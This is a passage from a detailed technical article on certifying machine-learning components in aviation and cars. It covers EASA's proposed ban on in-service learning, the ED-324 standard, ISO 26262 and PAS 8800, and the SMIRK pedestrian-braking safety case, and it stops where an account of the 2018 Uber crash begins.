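EASA's concept paper, which uses Daedalean's landing system as an example, told applicants what the agency would probably ask of them but had no legal force. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a draft for public comment, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, as a first step towards formal requirements. Under the draft, developers may use machine learning to build a safety-related component, but the component may not keep learning in operation.

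*Navigating the Runway*, an article about the proposal from the trade publisher Halldale, quotes EASA as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". EASA accepts frozen models and expects developers to train offline and introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes. The agency prefaced the ban with "at this stage", so it may be temporary.

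### Article 108 and the status of the proposal

The proposal's legal origin is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Aviation already had its own regulator and approval procedures, so legislators did not apply these requirements to aircraft directly. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108*) when the European Commission adopts aviation rules about AI systems that serve as safety components.

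The original article omitted some parts of the aviation regulation, and in mid-2026 an amending law added the same duty to seven more articles. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on that law, describes the change as a technical correction that leaves aviation's existing authorities and procedures in place.

The ban on learning in service is EASA's own choice, since neither law requires it. The AI Act lets high-risk systems keep learning if their developers guard against harmful feedback loops. EASA could therefore relax the ban without a change to the Act.

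NPA 2025-07 sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. A second proposal will connect this framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic control. The comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA does not appear to have adopted either proposal by early December 2026.

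Applicants already have to deal with the limits, however. Until formal rules exist, EASA sets requirements for each project through Special Conditions and Certification Review Items, which settle how an unusual design can comply. It bases these requirements on the concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that systems that warn of runway overruns would likely come first, followed by traffic detection.

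### The reasons for the ban

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) points out that a learned model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it. Developers who train a model on the ground can check the data for errors and gaps before anyone relies on the result, but if training continues in flight, the model also learns from unchecked data on whatever the aircraft encounters.

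Approval also applies to only one set of weights. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on their draft standard, treats a model in service as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It has no category for a model that was correct when engineers tested it but has changed since.

Online learning would also make the training software safety-critical. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training software as little as possible, which they can do because they test the finished network. An aircraft that learned in flight would use its new weights before anyone had tested them, so the applicant would have to show that the training software could not produce a dangerous network.

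A learning system also needs a way to measure its error. The F-15's controller did this by comparing the aircraft's motion with a reference model. A network that finds runways has no such measure in flight, because nobody labels the images as they arrive. It could learn from satellite positioning or from its own earlier estimates, but it would then learn their errors as well.

Learning in service would also make accidents harder to investigate. If one of Daedalean's landing networks updated its weights after every picture, six times a second, it would go through 21,600 versions an hour, which would take about 190 GB to store. Otherwise, the starting weights and every picture would have to be kept in order, and the whole calculation repeated exactly. With a frozen model, investigators need only the part number and the recorded inputs.

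These reasons apply less strongly to a controller with 23 capped weights than to an image network with millions, but EASA's ban covers both. The F-15 flights are poor evidence for an exception, since even that small network led a pilot into oscillation. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's current limits to a shortage of operating experience and accepted assurance techniques, and expect the agency to revisit the limits as the techniques improve.

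### One update, step by step

Suppose EASA had approved a landing system like Daedalean's, and crews reported that it often lost guidance at airports with parallel runways, as the prototype did at Vero Beach. The manufacturer could correct the fault by releasing a new version:

1. Engineers collect and label pictures of parallel runways. EASA's data objectives require them to check the labels and to show that the enlarged data set is complete and still representative, because adding many pictures of one kind can distort the mix.
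2. They analyse the impact of the change to decide which evidence they have to produce again. The database and the tracking software may be unaffected, but retraining can alter every weight in a network.
3. They retrain the network on the ground and record the data, settings and software they used, so that an auditor can trace how this version came about.
4. They test the new network on data that played no part in training, and show again that it meets its performance targets throughout the operational design domain.
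5. They convert it for the flight computer and check that the conversion has not degraded it.
6. They submit the change for approval. European rules divide design changes into minor and major. EASA usually has to approve a major change, while a manufacturer with the right authorisation can approve a minor one itself.
7. Airlines install the new version, and the manufacturer monitors its performance.

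Step 6 is harder to settle for a network than for ordinary software. A reviewer can read a one-line edit to a program and see how far its effects reach. Each of the four runway-measuring networks in Daedalean's system has about 2.25 million weights, and a reviewer can't tell how far a change reaches by comparing the old values with the new ones. An argument that the change is minor therefore has to rest on the tests in step 4.

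Those tests can hide new faults. Suppose the approved version misreads 1,000 of 100,000 test pictures and the new one misreads 900. The new version may have corrected 300 of the old errors and introduced 200 on pictures that the old version read correctly. The average does not show whether those 200 are scattered or all come from one airport.

The test pictures also lose value with repeated use. If engineers study the pictures that one version failed and collect similar ones to train the next version, they have fitted it partly to the test and need new test pictures to measure it fairly.

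Showing that the tests cover the whole operational design domain is another recurring burden. EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into boxes, as Daedalean did, and checking how stable the model is in each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this a significant engineering hurdle when the conditions have many dimensions.

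For step 7, EASA expects organisations to define measurable indicators of performance, detect deviations from them and keep records that support oversight and investigations. Whether this works depends on how often the system is used. If it normally loses guidance on 2% of approaches and new runway markings double that rate, engineers will see about four failures in 100 approaches instead of two, which could easily be chance. After 1,000 approaches they will see about 40 instead of 20, which is almost certainly not chance. Lost guidance is easy to count because the system reports it. Guidance that is wrong without a warning will go unnoticed unless somebody compares it with another source.

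Until EASA approves the new version, the fleet keeps flying with a known fault, and the manufacturer may have to forbid use of the system at airports with parallel runways. This delay is one of the main drawbacks of freezing a model. But the manufacturer can retrain the network on data from the whole fleet, and every aircraft then receives the same tested version. An aircraft that learned on its own would have data only from its own approaches, and might make its first mistakes at a new kind of airport with passengers on board.

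### How critical a learned component may be

EASA's second main limit depends on how much harm a failure could do. In Issue 02 of the concept paper, published in March 2024, EASA said it would initially accept only applications whose learned components contain no software or hardware at item development assurance level (IDAL) A or B. An IDAL is the assurance level of a single piece of software or hardware. For models trained without labels, EASA would accept nothing above level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a learned component cannot get a lower level simply because it is a small part of a larger system.

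The limits on Levels A and B appear to remain in place. EASA told Halldale that the 2025 proposal restricts criticality "initially". Two months after the agency released a draft of Issue 03, Christensen and colleagues still described EASA's guidance as covering only software whose failure would be minor or major (Levels D and C).

The draft may allow one exception. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on its opening chapters, reports that a system with a demonstrated net safety benefit could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. If EASA keeps this provision, a learned component at Level C might be able to perform a function that would otherwise need Level B. Certification has traditionally considered only the harm a failure could do, without giving credit for the accidents a system prevents.

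Test statistics partly support the limits, because even a perfect result on a large set of test pictures falls far short of demonstrating the failure rates required for Level A and B functions. The limits make less sense for a network whose developer can check every input.

### Reinforcement learning and flight without supervision

EASA also grades AI systems by how much authority they have. These AI levels are separate from assurance levels, so every component has both.

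| AI level | What the system does | First issue of the concept paper to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps people gather information or make decisions | Issue 01 (2021) |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically, under human oversight | Issue 02 (2024) |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Proposed Issue 03 (2026) |

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person responsible may be at a remote station or not present at all (EASA, 2026). It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which a program reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

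Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the pilot school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 3 approvals before 2035, and none before 2050 for systems that people cannot override. The limits on criticality will also constrain many of these systems, as they would Daedalean's landing system if it steered an aircraft with no pilot.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. It follows a policy π, a rule that chooses an action in each situation, and receives a numerical reward r after each step. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total,

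J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where T is the number of steps and E is the average over many runs. This resembles learning in service, but the training can finish before approval. A collision-avoidance program could learn from millions of simulated encounters and then fly with fixed weights.

The program still needs different evidence than a network that learned from labelled pictures does. Engineers usually have no list of correct actions to compare with its answers. The situations it meets also depend on its own choices, because turning early leads to different encounters than turning late. Retraining the program therefore changes the mix of situations engineers have to test it in, and recordings made with the old version may no longer be representative.

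Engineers can instead run complete simulated flights and count the failures. After ten million independent encounters without a collision, they could conclude that the collision rate is below about 1.4 per million encounters, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. But this result applies only to the simulator. A program trained there may have learned to exploit its flaws, for example by relying on a turn slightly faster than the real aircraft can manage.

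Guidance can therefore cover reinforcement learning without permitting online learning. EASA's announcement of Issue 03 does not mention relaxing the ban. In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA includes configuration control in AI assurance and suggests that authorities ask how an operator would detect data drift after deployment. Both measures suit a fixed model that people monitor and occasionally replace.

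### Open-ended training followed by a freeze

The ban applies to learning after release and does not limit how long a system trains beforehand. A developer could use open-ended training, in which a program keeps generating new tasks for itself with no fixed data set or natural end point, then stop the process, fix the weights and submit the result. Such a system would comply with the ban, but it would go beyond what current standards cover, because they deal mainly with learning from labelled examples.

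The system would still have to meet the rest of EASA's objectives. The developer would have to declare an operational design domain and show that the system performs well throughout it, whatever else it had learned to do. The data objectives would be awkward to apply, because they assume that engineers specify, collect and check a data set. The developer could record every generated task and analyse how well the tasks cover the declared conditions. Alternatively, the developer could rely mostly on tests of the finished system, but these should not come from the same generator, or they will have the same gaps.

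Unintended behaviour is a bigger problem. EASA lists its absence among the main things applicants must show for any learned system, but one trained on thousands of tasks can do many things that no requirement mentions. Nobody can search a set of weights for surplus abilities the way traceability exposes surplus code. The applicant therefore has to argue that these abilities will not appear inside the operational design domain, or that something outside the network will contain them.

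Fixed weights do not always mean fixed behaviour, either. Some networks carry a memory h from one moment to the next:

hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ; w), output = f(xₜ, hₜ; w).

The weights w never change, but the output depends on every input the network has received since its last memory reset. A network trained on many simulated aircraft, some of them damaged, can learn to use this memory to work out how the aircraft it is flying responds and adjust to it. The F-15 controller made similar adjustments, but by changing its weights.

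Adaptation through memory is easier to verify than online learning, because engineers can clear the memory before each flight and test from the same starting point. But they have to test long sequences of inputs instead of single ones, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length. EASA's statement to Halldale refers to "continuous or online learning" and does not make clear whether that includes adaptation through memory.

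### The joint standard

ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The August 2025 draft is as narrow in scope as EASA's limits, covering only frozen models that learned from labelled examples, up to Level C and the equivalent grades for air traffic systems. If a hazard analysis calls for a stricter level, developers cannot use the standard. The committee says it excluded online learning to limit risk while the technology is new.

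The committee has taken longer than it planned. It began work in 2019, and the first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report, with a target date of 30 June 2027, will compare the standard with what reinforcement learning would need. The committee intends to cover reinforcement learning in the standard's second issue.

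The delay matters to EASA, which has to write rules in response to the AI Act and wants the standard ready in time to support them. The FAA has a different concern, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model that ends up in the aircraft. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for each system and provide evidence on:

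- how closely the model's output matches the expected output
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- the size of error to expect in use
- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

If approval depends mainly on measurements of the finished model, a retrained version can qualify by passing the same measurements, and its training history matters less. This would also suit systems from open-ended training, whose history is hard to review. However, measurements cover only what somebody thought to measure. Evidence about the development process can reveal other problems, such as training images that leaked into the test set and inflated the results.

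### "Learned" and "learning" AI at the FAA

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The agency's first approvals will focus on learned AI. For now, this has much the same effect as EASA's ban, although the FAA presents it as an order of priority. The FAA prefers to build its guidance from individual projects, starting with functions whose failure would matter little, and to write general standards later.

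One such project is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed too much computing power. Collins deliberately chose a Level D function, since the pilots decide whether to follow the advice. It gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an Issue Paper, its usual document for settling new questions in a project. This account comes partly from the applicant, because Darren Cofer, one of Bezzecchi's co-authors, works at Collins.

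The agreement shows that a frozen network can fit within existing US procedures, at least at Level D. The case is favourable, however, because an existing algorithm can supply the correct answers for testing, as with ACAS Xu, whereas a camera system has no such algorithm. The agreement also sets no precedent for a network that keeps learning.

### Too loose or too strict

Pilots, manufacturers and researchers disagree about EASA's limits, but in their published objections they focus mostly on authority, criticality and evidence, and rarely ask for online learning.

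The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, thinks the rules risk being too loose. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. EASA's Level 2 already gives AI limited authority, since these systems take some actions automatically under human oversight. The association also considers any system unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how it reaches its decisions. Applied strictly, that standard would exclude most neural networks, and freezing their weights would not help because a fixed network is just as hard to understand.

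The association also wants manufacturers to use data from pilots only with their collective consent, and only within the scope of the system originally certified. This could delay offline retraining, which depends on recordings from service. A manufacturer that wanted cockpit recordings to correct the parallel-runway fault might need the unions' agreement as well as EASA's approval. If the new version also handled night landings, the pilots could argue that it went beyond the original system.

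Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, accept the current limits as reflecting the industry's limited experience. They object mainly that EASA and the FAA are taking different approaches. A manufacturer that has to satisfy both may need two sets of evidence, and they warn that the cost could keep useful applications off the market. They want authorities to approve a system once and accept that approval everywhere, as authorities broadly do for conventional avionics.

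Christensen and colleagues' safety nets are the best argument that the limits are too strict. With its safety net, a collision-avoidance network gives the same advice as the original table. But a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, so the function would need a level at which EASA accepts no learned components, which would rule out the network but not the table. A limit based only on the severity of failure does not account for the strength of the evidence. EASA could allow exceptions for components that applicants have verified exhaustively, though few learned systems have few enough inputs for that.

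Zietsman sees a gap in ED-324 and NPA 2025-07, neither of which sets a structural test of whether the document governing an AI system is complete. EASA's method of dividing the declared conditions into boxes does not fill the gap, because it would not have revealed the river that Daedalean's prototype mistook for a runway.

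## ISO 26262 and a network that brakes for pedestrians

New aircraft components need an authority's approval before they fly, but few car components go through a comparable review. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles. ISO 26262 is a voluntary standard that manufacturers and suppliers write into their contracts. According to ISO, the standard's part on hazard analysis excludes a system's "nominal performance", meaning how well the system does its job when nothing is broken. A network that misses a pedestrian while every part works as designed therefore falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448.

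### Grading an unwanted stop

An emergency-braking system can fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it can brake hard for nothing, which engineers call ghost braking. Of the three ratings that determine a hazard's ASIL, severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the full table of results. These are the rows for S3, where QM means that ordinary quality management is enough:

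| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

SMIRK, an openly published emergency-braking system, could brake fully on a country road when nothing is in the way and another car is following close behind. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) rated this hazard in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They judged the severity high because the crash could be fatal, and the controllability very low because the driver has no chance to counteract the braking. The hazard gets ASIL D if those ratings mean S3 and C3 and cars follow each other often enough for E4.

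Engineers can argue that the following driver can normally stop in time, which would make the controllability rating C2 and lower the hazard to ASIL C. They can also cap the braking so that a rear-end collision would cause only light or moderate injuries (S1), which lowers the hazard to ASIL B even at E4 and C3. Abbaspour and colleagues place some types of unintended braking at ASIL C and some types of unwanted deceleration at ASIL D.

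Missing a pedestrian can also be fatal, but Borg and colleagues rated the hazard as easily controllable (C1) because the driver can still brake. That rating limits the hazard to ASIL B at most, and to QM if the situation is rare enough for E2. The standard can therefore require more evidence against ghost braking than against a failure to brake for a person. This result assumes an attentive driver, although automatic braking is most useful when the driver isn't watching the road.

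### Methods instead of objectives

The ASIL passes from the hazard to the software requirements that control it. In place of DO-178C's objectives, Part 6 of ISO 26262 has tables of methods for each phase of software development, which mark each method as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or neither (o) at that level. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reproduce the table of error-handling mechanisms from the 2011 edition:

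| Mechanism | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

A developer may use a method that is not in the tables but has to explain why it serves the same purpose.

ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. IEC 61508 grades functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The software architecture table in its 2010 edition includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration", in which a system rearranges its own software after a failure. The table has no recommendation for or against either technique at SIL 1 and marks both as not recommended at SIL 2 to 4. A developer who uses one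 where it is not recommended has to justify the choice. The IEC has been preparing a third edition.

This entry covers only AI that corrects faults while the system runs, though engineers sometimes cite it as a ban on neural networks. NASA's F-15 controller, which changed its weights to compensate for a jammed tail surface, comes close to that description, unlike a pedestrian detector with fixed weights. The error-handling table in ISO 26262 mentions neither technique.

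### How many methods fit a trained network

Salay and colleagues counted 75 methods in Part 6 of the 2011 edition, 34 for individual software units and the rest for the architecture that connects them. They assumed a developer would use machine learning only inside units, and sorted the 34 methods into those that apply directly to machine learning, those that need adapting and those that do not apply.

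About 40% of the methods, roughly 14, did not apply because they are about program code. One forbids using the same variable name for more than one purpose, which means nothing for a set of weights. Other methods need adapting, such as a walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together. The methods that carried over were mostly tests that ignore how a component works inside, such as trying inputs at the edges of the allowed range. Fault injection also carried over, because a tester can break connections or change weights at random to see what happens.

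A larger share of the highly recommended methods applied directly, but most of those that did were highly recommended at the lower ASILs, so the gap was widest where the standard is strictest. The 40% is still a rough measure, since it depends on the researchers' own sorting and counts a naming rule the same as a major test method.

They also found problems that no list of methods would fix. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component's behaviour completely and check each refinement against that specification. A training set is always incomplete, and nobody can write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian. They recommended that the standard:

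- define hazards broadly enough to include harm from the way drivers and automation interact, such as a driver who stops paying attention
- require tools that look for faults specific to machine learning, such as bad training data
- accept partial specifications for perception, along with requirements for training data and backup measures for when the network is wrong
- discourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands
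- state the intent of each method, so that developers of learned components can meet it in another way.

A partial specification can still be useful. If no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, a simple program can discard any pedestrian detection taller than that. The advice against end-to-end learning has had less influence. Companies such as Tesla and Wayve have since built driving systems that way.

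*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) went through every requirement in Part 6 of ISO 26262 and proposed adaptations for supervised learning (training on labelled examples). The standard's second edition, published that December, did not include such adaptations.

### SMIRK's requirements

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK to show what a complete safety case for a learned car component would look like, because companies rarely publish theirs. It runs only in a driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and makes each decision in steps:

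1. A radar detects an object, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object looks like the training data.
4. A few hand-written rules reject physically impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. The car brakes at full power.

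The system must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this requirement into two parts, one for each hazard. The network must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision, and the system must reject objects that do not resemble the training data. The team then set numerical limits, such as finding at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.

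The 93% came from a worked example in published guidance. The team checked that it was adequate for SMIRK but did not derive it from an acceptable accident rate. Such numbers can be far from the failure rates associated with an ASIL. The limit on false detections was 0.1% of images, which would allow 36 an hour if the network ran all the time on a camera taking ten pictures a second. By comparison, ISO 26262's target for random hardware failures at ASIL D is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. SMIRK's radar reduces the number of images the network has to judge, but nobody calculated by how much.

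The operational design domain is limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed.

### Eight simulated people

The team generated all its pictures in the simulator. Eight human figures, including a child and a construction worker, each performed 616 scenarios that varied their speed, distance and direction. Five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, crossed the road in another 100 scenarios as examples of objects the car should not brake for. The simulator tracks the position of every figure, so it labelled the pictures automatically.

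The team then divided the figures, so that no person in the training data appeared in the tests:

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Three adults | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Two adults | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This avoids the problem Daedalean had with its runway pictures, when nearly identical frames ended up in both the training and validation data. But the verification set of 208,884 pictures shows only three people, so it gives little evidence about the variety of real pedestrians.

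Simulated data also gave the detector very few examples of what to ignore. A camera on a real road records thousands of things that are not pedestrians, such as signs, bushes and shadows, but a simulator contains only what a programmer adds. Borg and colleagues found that the detector could not tell people from simple shapes until they added pictures of cylinders to the training data.

### Rejecting unfamiliar objects

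The detector is a standard network called YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million weights. The check in step 3 uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a small set of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. It learns to do this well for pictures like those in its training data, so a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar object. If xᵢ is the value of pixel i in the original and x′ᵢ its value in the copy, the score is

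E = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

and SMIRK rejects the object if E is above 0.004.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole picture, but the background obscured the differences between a person and a cone. Cropping to the detected object and stretching it to a standard shape worked better. The check was still unreliable for objects closer than 10 metres, so SMIRK switches it off at that range. Once the check rejects an object, SMIRK keeps it rejected whatever later pictures show.

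Engineers who had taken no part in developing the network ran the verification tests:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

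The last row does not support Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK met all its requirements. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the test tables use a limit of 3%. With the check switched on, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The check also did more harm than the averages show. Within 80 metres it removed 307 false detections but rejected 2,762 correct ones, all less than 50 metres away. Of those correct detections, 2,546 were of the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data. None of the three adults in the development data was a road worker, so his clothes may have made him look unfamiliar. The project's log of known errors covers distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and very close objects, but not this error. Because a rejected object stays rejected, rejecting a road worker in one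 image could stop the car from braking for him at all.

### The simulated drives

The team also tested the whole system in simulated drives. The possible starting positions, speeds, angles and figures combine into 2,430 pedestrian scenarios. The team chose 25 that together include every pair of values at least once, added 13 scenarios with shapes, and then repeated all of them with small random changes.

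SMIRK started braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds. In two of them it still hit the pedestrian, who had started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. In one, it slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres a second before impact. In the other, it slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres a second before hitting a running pedestrian. The car had about a second to brake and should have lost much more speed, so the simulation of that run needs checking.

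SMIRK did not brake for a geometric shape in any of 26 runs. The true rate of ghost braking could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. The runs also used only clean shapes on an empty road.

### The safety case and its gaps

The safety case follows a method called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set it out in six stages, each of which ends with a written argument and the evidence for it. For SMIRK, these contain:

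| AMLAS stage | SMIRK's evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The two hazards, the system's design and its operating conditions |
| 2. Safety requirements | Numerical limits, after a formal inspection by the project's partners |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, the three data sets and automated checks on them |
| 4. Learning | A log of training decisions and the internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Results on the verification data |
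| 6. Deployment | The simulated drives and the log of known errors |

The safety case's top claim is that the pedestrian-recognition component satisfies its assigned safety requirements within its operational design domain. The case assumes that those requirements are right because AMLAS takes them as an input from the wider safety process, and DO-178C makes the same assumption about system requirements. Writing out the argument still lets an outsider check each step, and the mismatch between the 1% and 3% limits came to light because the team published everything.

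The safety case supports no claim about real roads. Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they expect the data and deployment stages to change most in a real product. They gave all human figures one radar signature and all shapes another, so a more realistic radar model might have changed the results. They wrote the software in Python, which is unsuitable for safety-critical code, and they left deliberate attacks out of scope. Reviewers read the case as part of the paper, but no independent assessor judged it. Industrial partners were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply liability, so the team largely removed the record of who contributed what.

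Even for one pedestrian on an empty road, the safety case needed 34 documents. Including rain, night or traffic would add data requirements and tests at almost every stage.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car standards

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification for AI in series-production road vehicles. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI components and extends ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

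*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies the standards to a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. A wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, a fire. The network falls under PAS 8800. ISO 26262 covers any ordinary code that prepares the network's inputs, as well as a simple monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. ISO 21448 does not apply, because the function does not depend on complex sensors such as cameras.

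Abbaspour and colleagues show how engineers derive requirements under PAS 8800, using the example of a network that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. They start from the requirements on the whole system, then add others based on the properties the network needs, a safety analysis and weaknesses found in use. One of the nine resulting requirements is that the car must alert the driver and slow down if the network's confidence falls below 0.80. If tests show that the risk is too high, engineers tighten the limits, for instance by raising this threshold to 0.85, and test again.

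The example also shows how easily such numbers can conflict. One requirement sets a minimum of 99% correct answers and a maximum of one wrong answer in ten hours. At five answers a second, ten hours produce 180,000 answers, so the 99% minimum would allow 1,800 errors and has no effect alongside the one-error limit.

PAS 8800 describes a data life cycle that runs from requirements and design through safety analysis and testing to maintenance. Developers have to link each AI safety requirement to the data requirements that support it, and back, much as SMIRK's team did. These links replace part of the traceability that training removes, as they do in EASA's learning assurance. PAS 8800 also covers the assurance argument, including the categories of evidence, the balance between numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the result, and it gives an example argument structure.

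*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component, a step SMIRK's team also left out. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under some conditions. PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) also finds PAS 8800 incomplete for large language models in vehicles, for example when a slow answer delays steering.

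### Learning in the vehicle

A full clause of PAS 8800 covers the period after release. Manufacturers collect data from cars in use, evaluate the risks they find and periodically re-examine the assurance argument. Skoglund and colleagues explain why this is needed using their battery network, whose training data may stop matching real conditions over time.

No clause heading mentions learning in the vehicle. The relevant subclause covers "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", in that order, and Abbaspour and colleagues report that any modified AI system needs re-approval before it goes back into operation. A network that adjusted its own weights while driving would be a modified system after its first update, so the rule, read literally, has much the same effect as EASA's ban, although it doesn't name online learning.

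If SMIRK were a real product and drivers reported that it did not brake for road workers, the manufacturer would retrain and retest it offline, as an aircraft maker would correct a landing system. But unlike the aircraft maker, the manufacturer would in many cases approve the new version itself, because PAS 8800 is not a law and names no authority.

### The next editions

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 was still in force in early December 2026. Work on a new Part 6 began on 21 October 2024, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* shows that it has since reached the stage where ISO's member bodies vote on a draft. The vote on Part 8, which covers supporting processes, is listed as starting on 14 October 2026 in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. Such votes last 12 weeks, so this one would end in January 2027. UL's *What to Expect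 with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence as one of the topics to update.

PAS 8800 is due for revision too, according to ISO. It draws on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI in safety functions across all industries. The report sorts AI technologies into classes by how well existing safety standards can cover them. Existing standards are enough for Class I, which for a car would mean applying ISO 26262 alone. For the class at the other extreme, no known set of methods is sufficient. A pedestrian detector probably belongs in between, where developers have to add methods specific to machine learning.

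TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements. ISO and the IEC have been developing a technical specification that includes requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It was still a draft in 2025 and may have been published since.

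## ISO 21448 and the Uber crash in Tempe

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part of a car works as designed. A well-documented example is a crash that happened before the standard existed. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a roof-mounted lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras. Uber's software did all the driving on a route the company had mapped beforehand. An operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by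 Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, or 20 metres a second, when its radar first detected Herzberg. She was crossing from the left at a point with no crosswalk.

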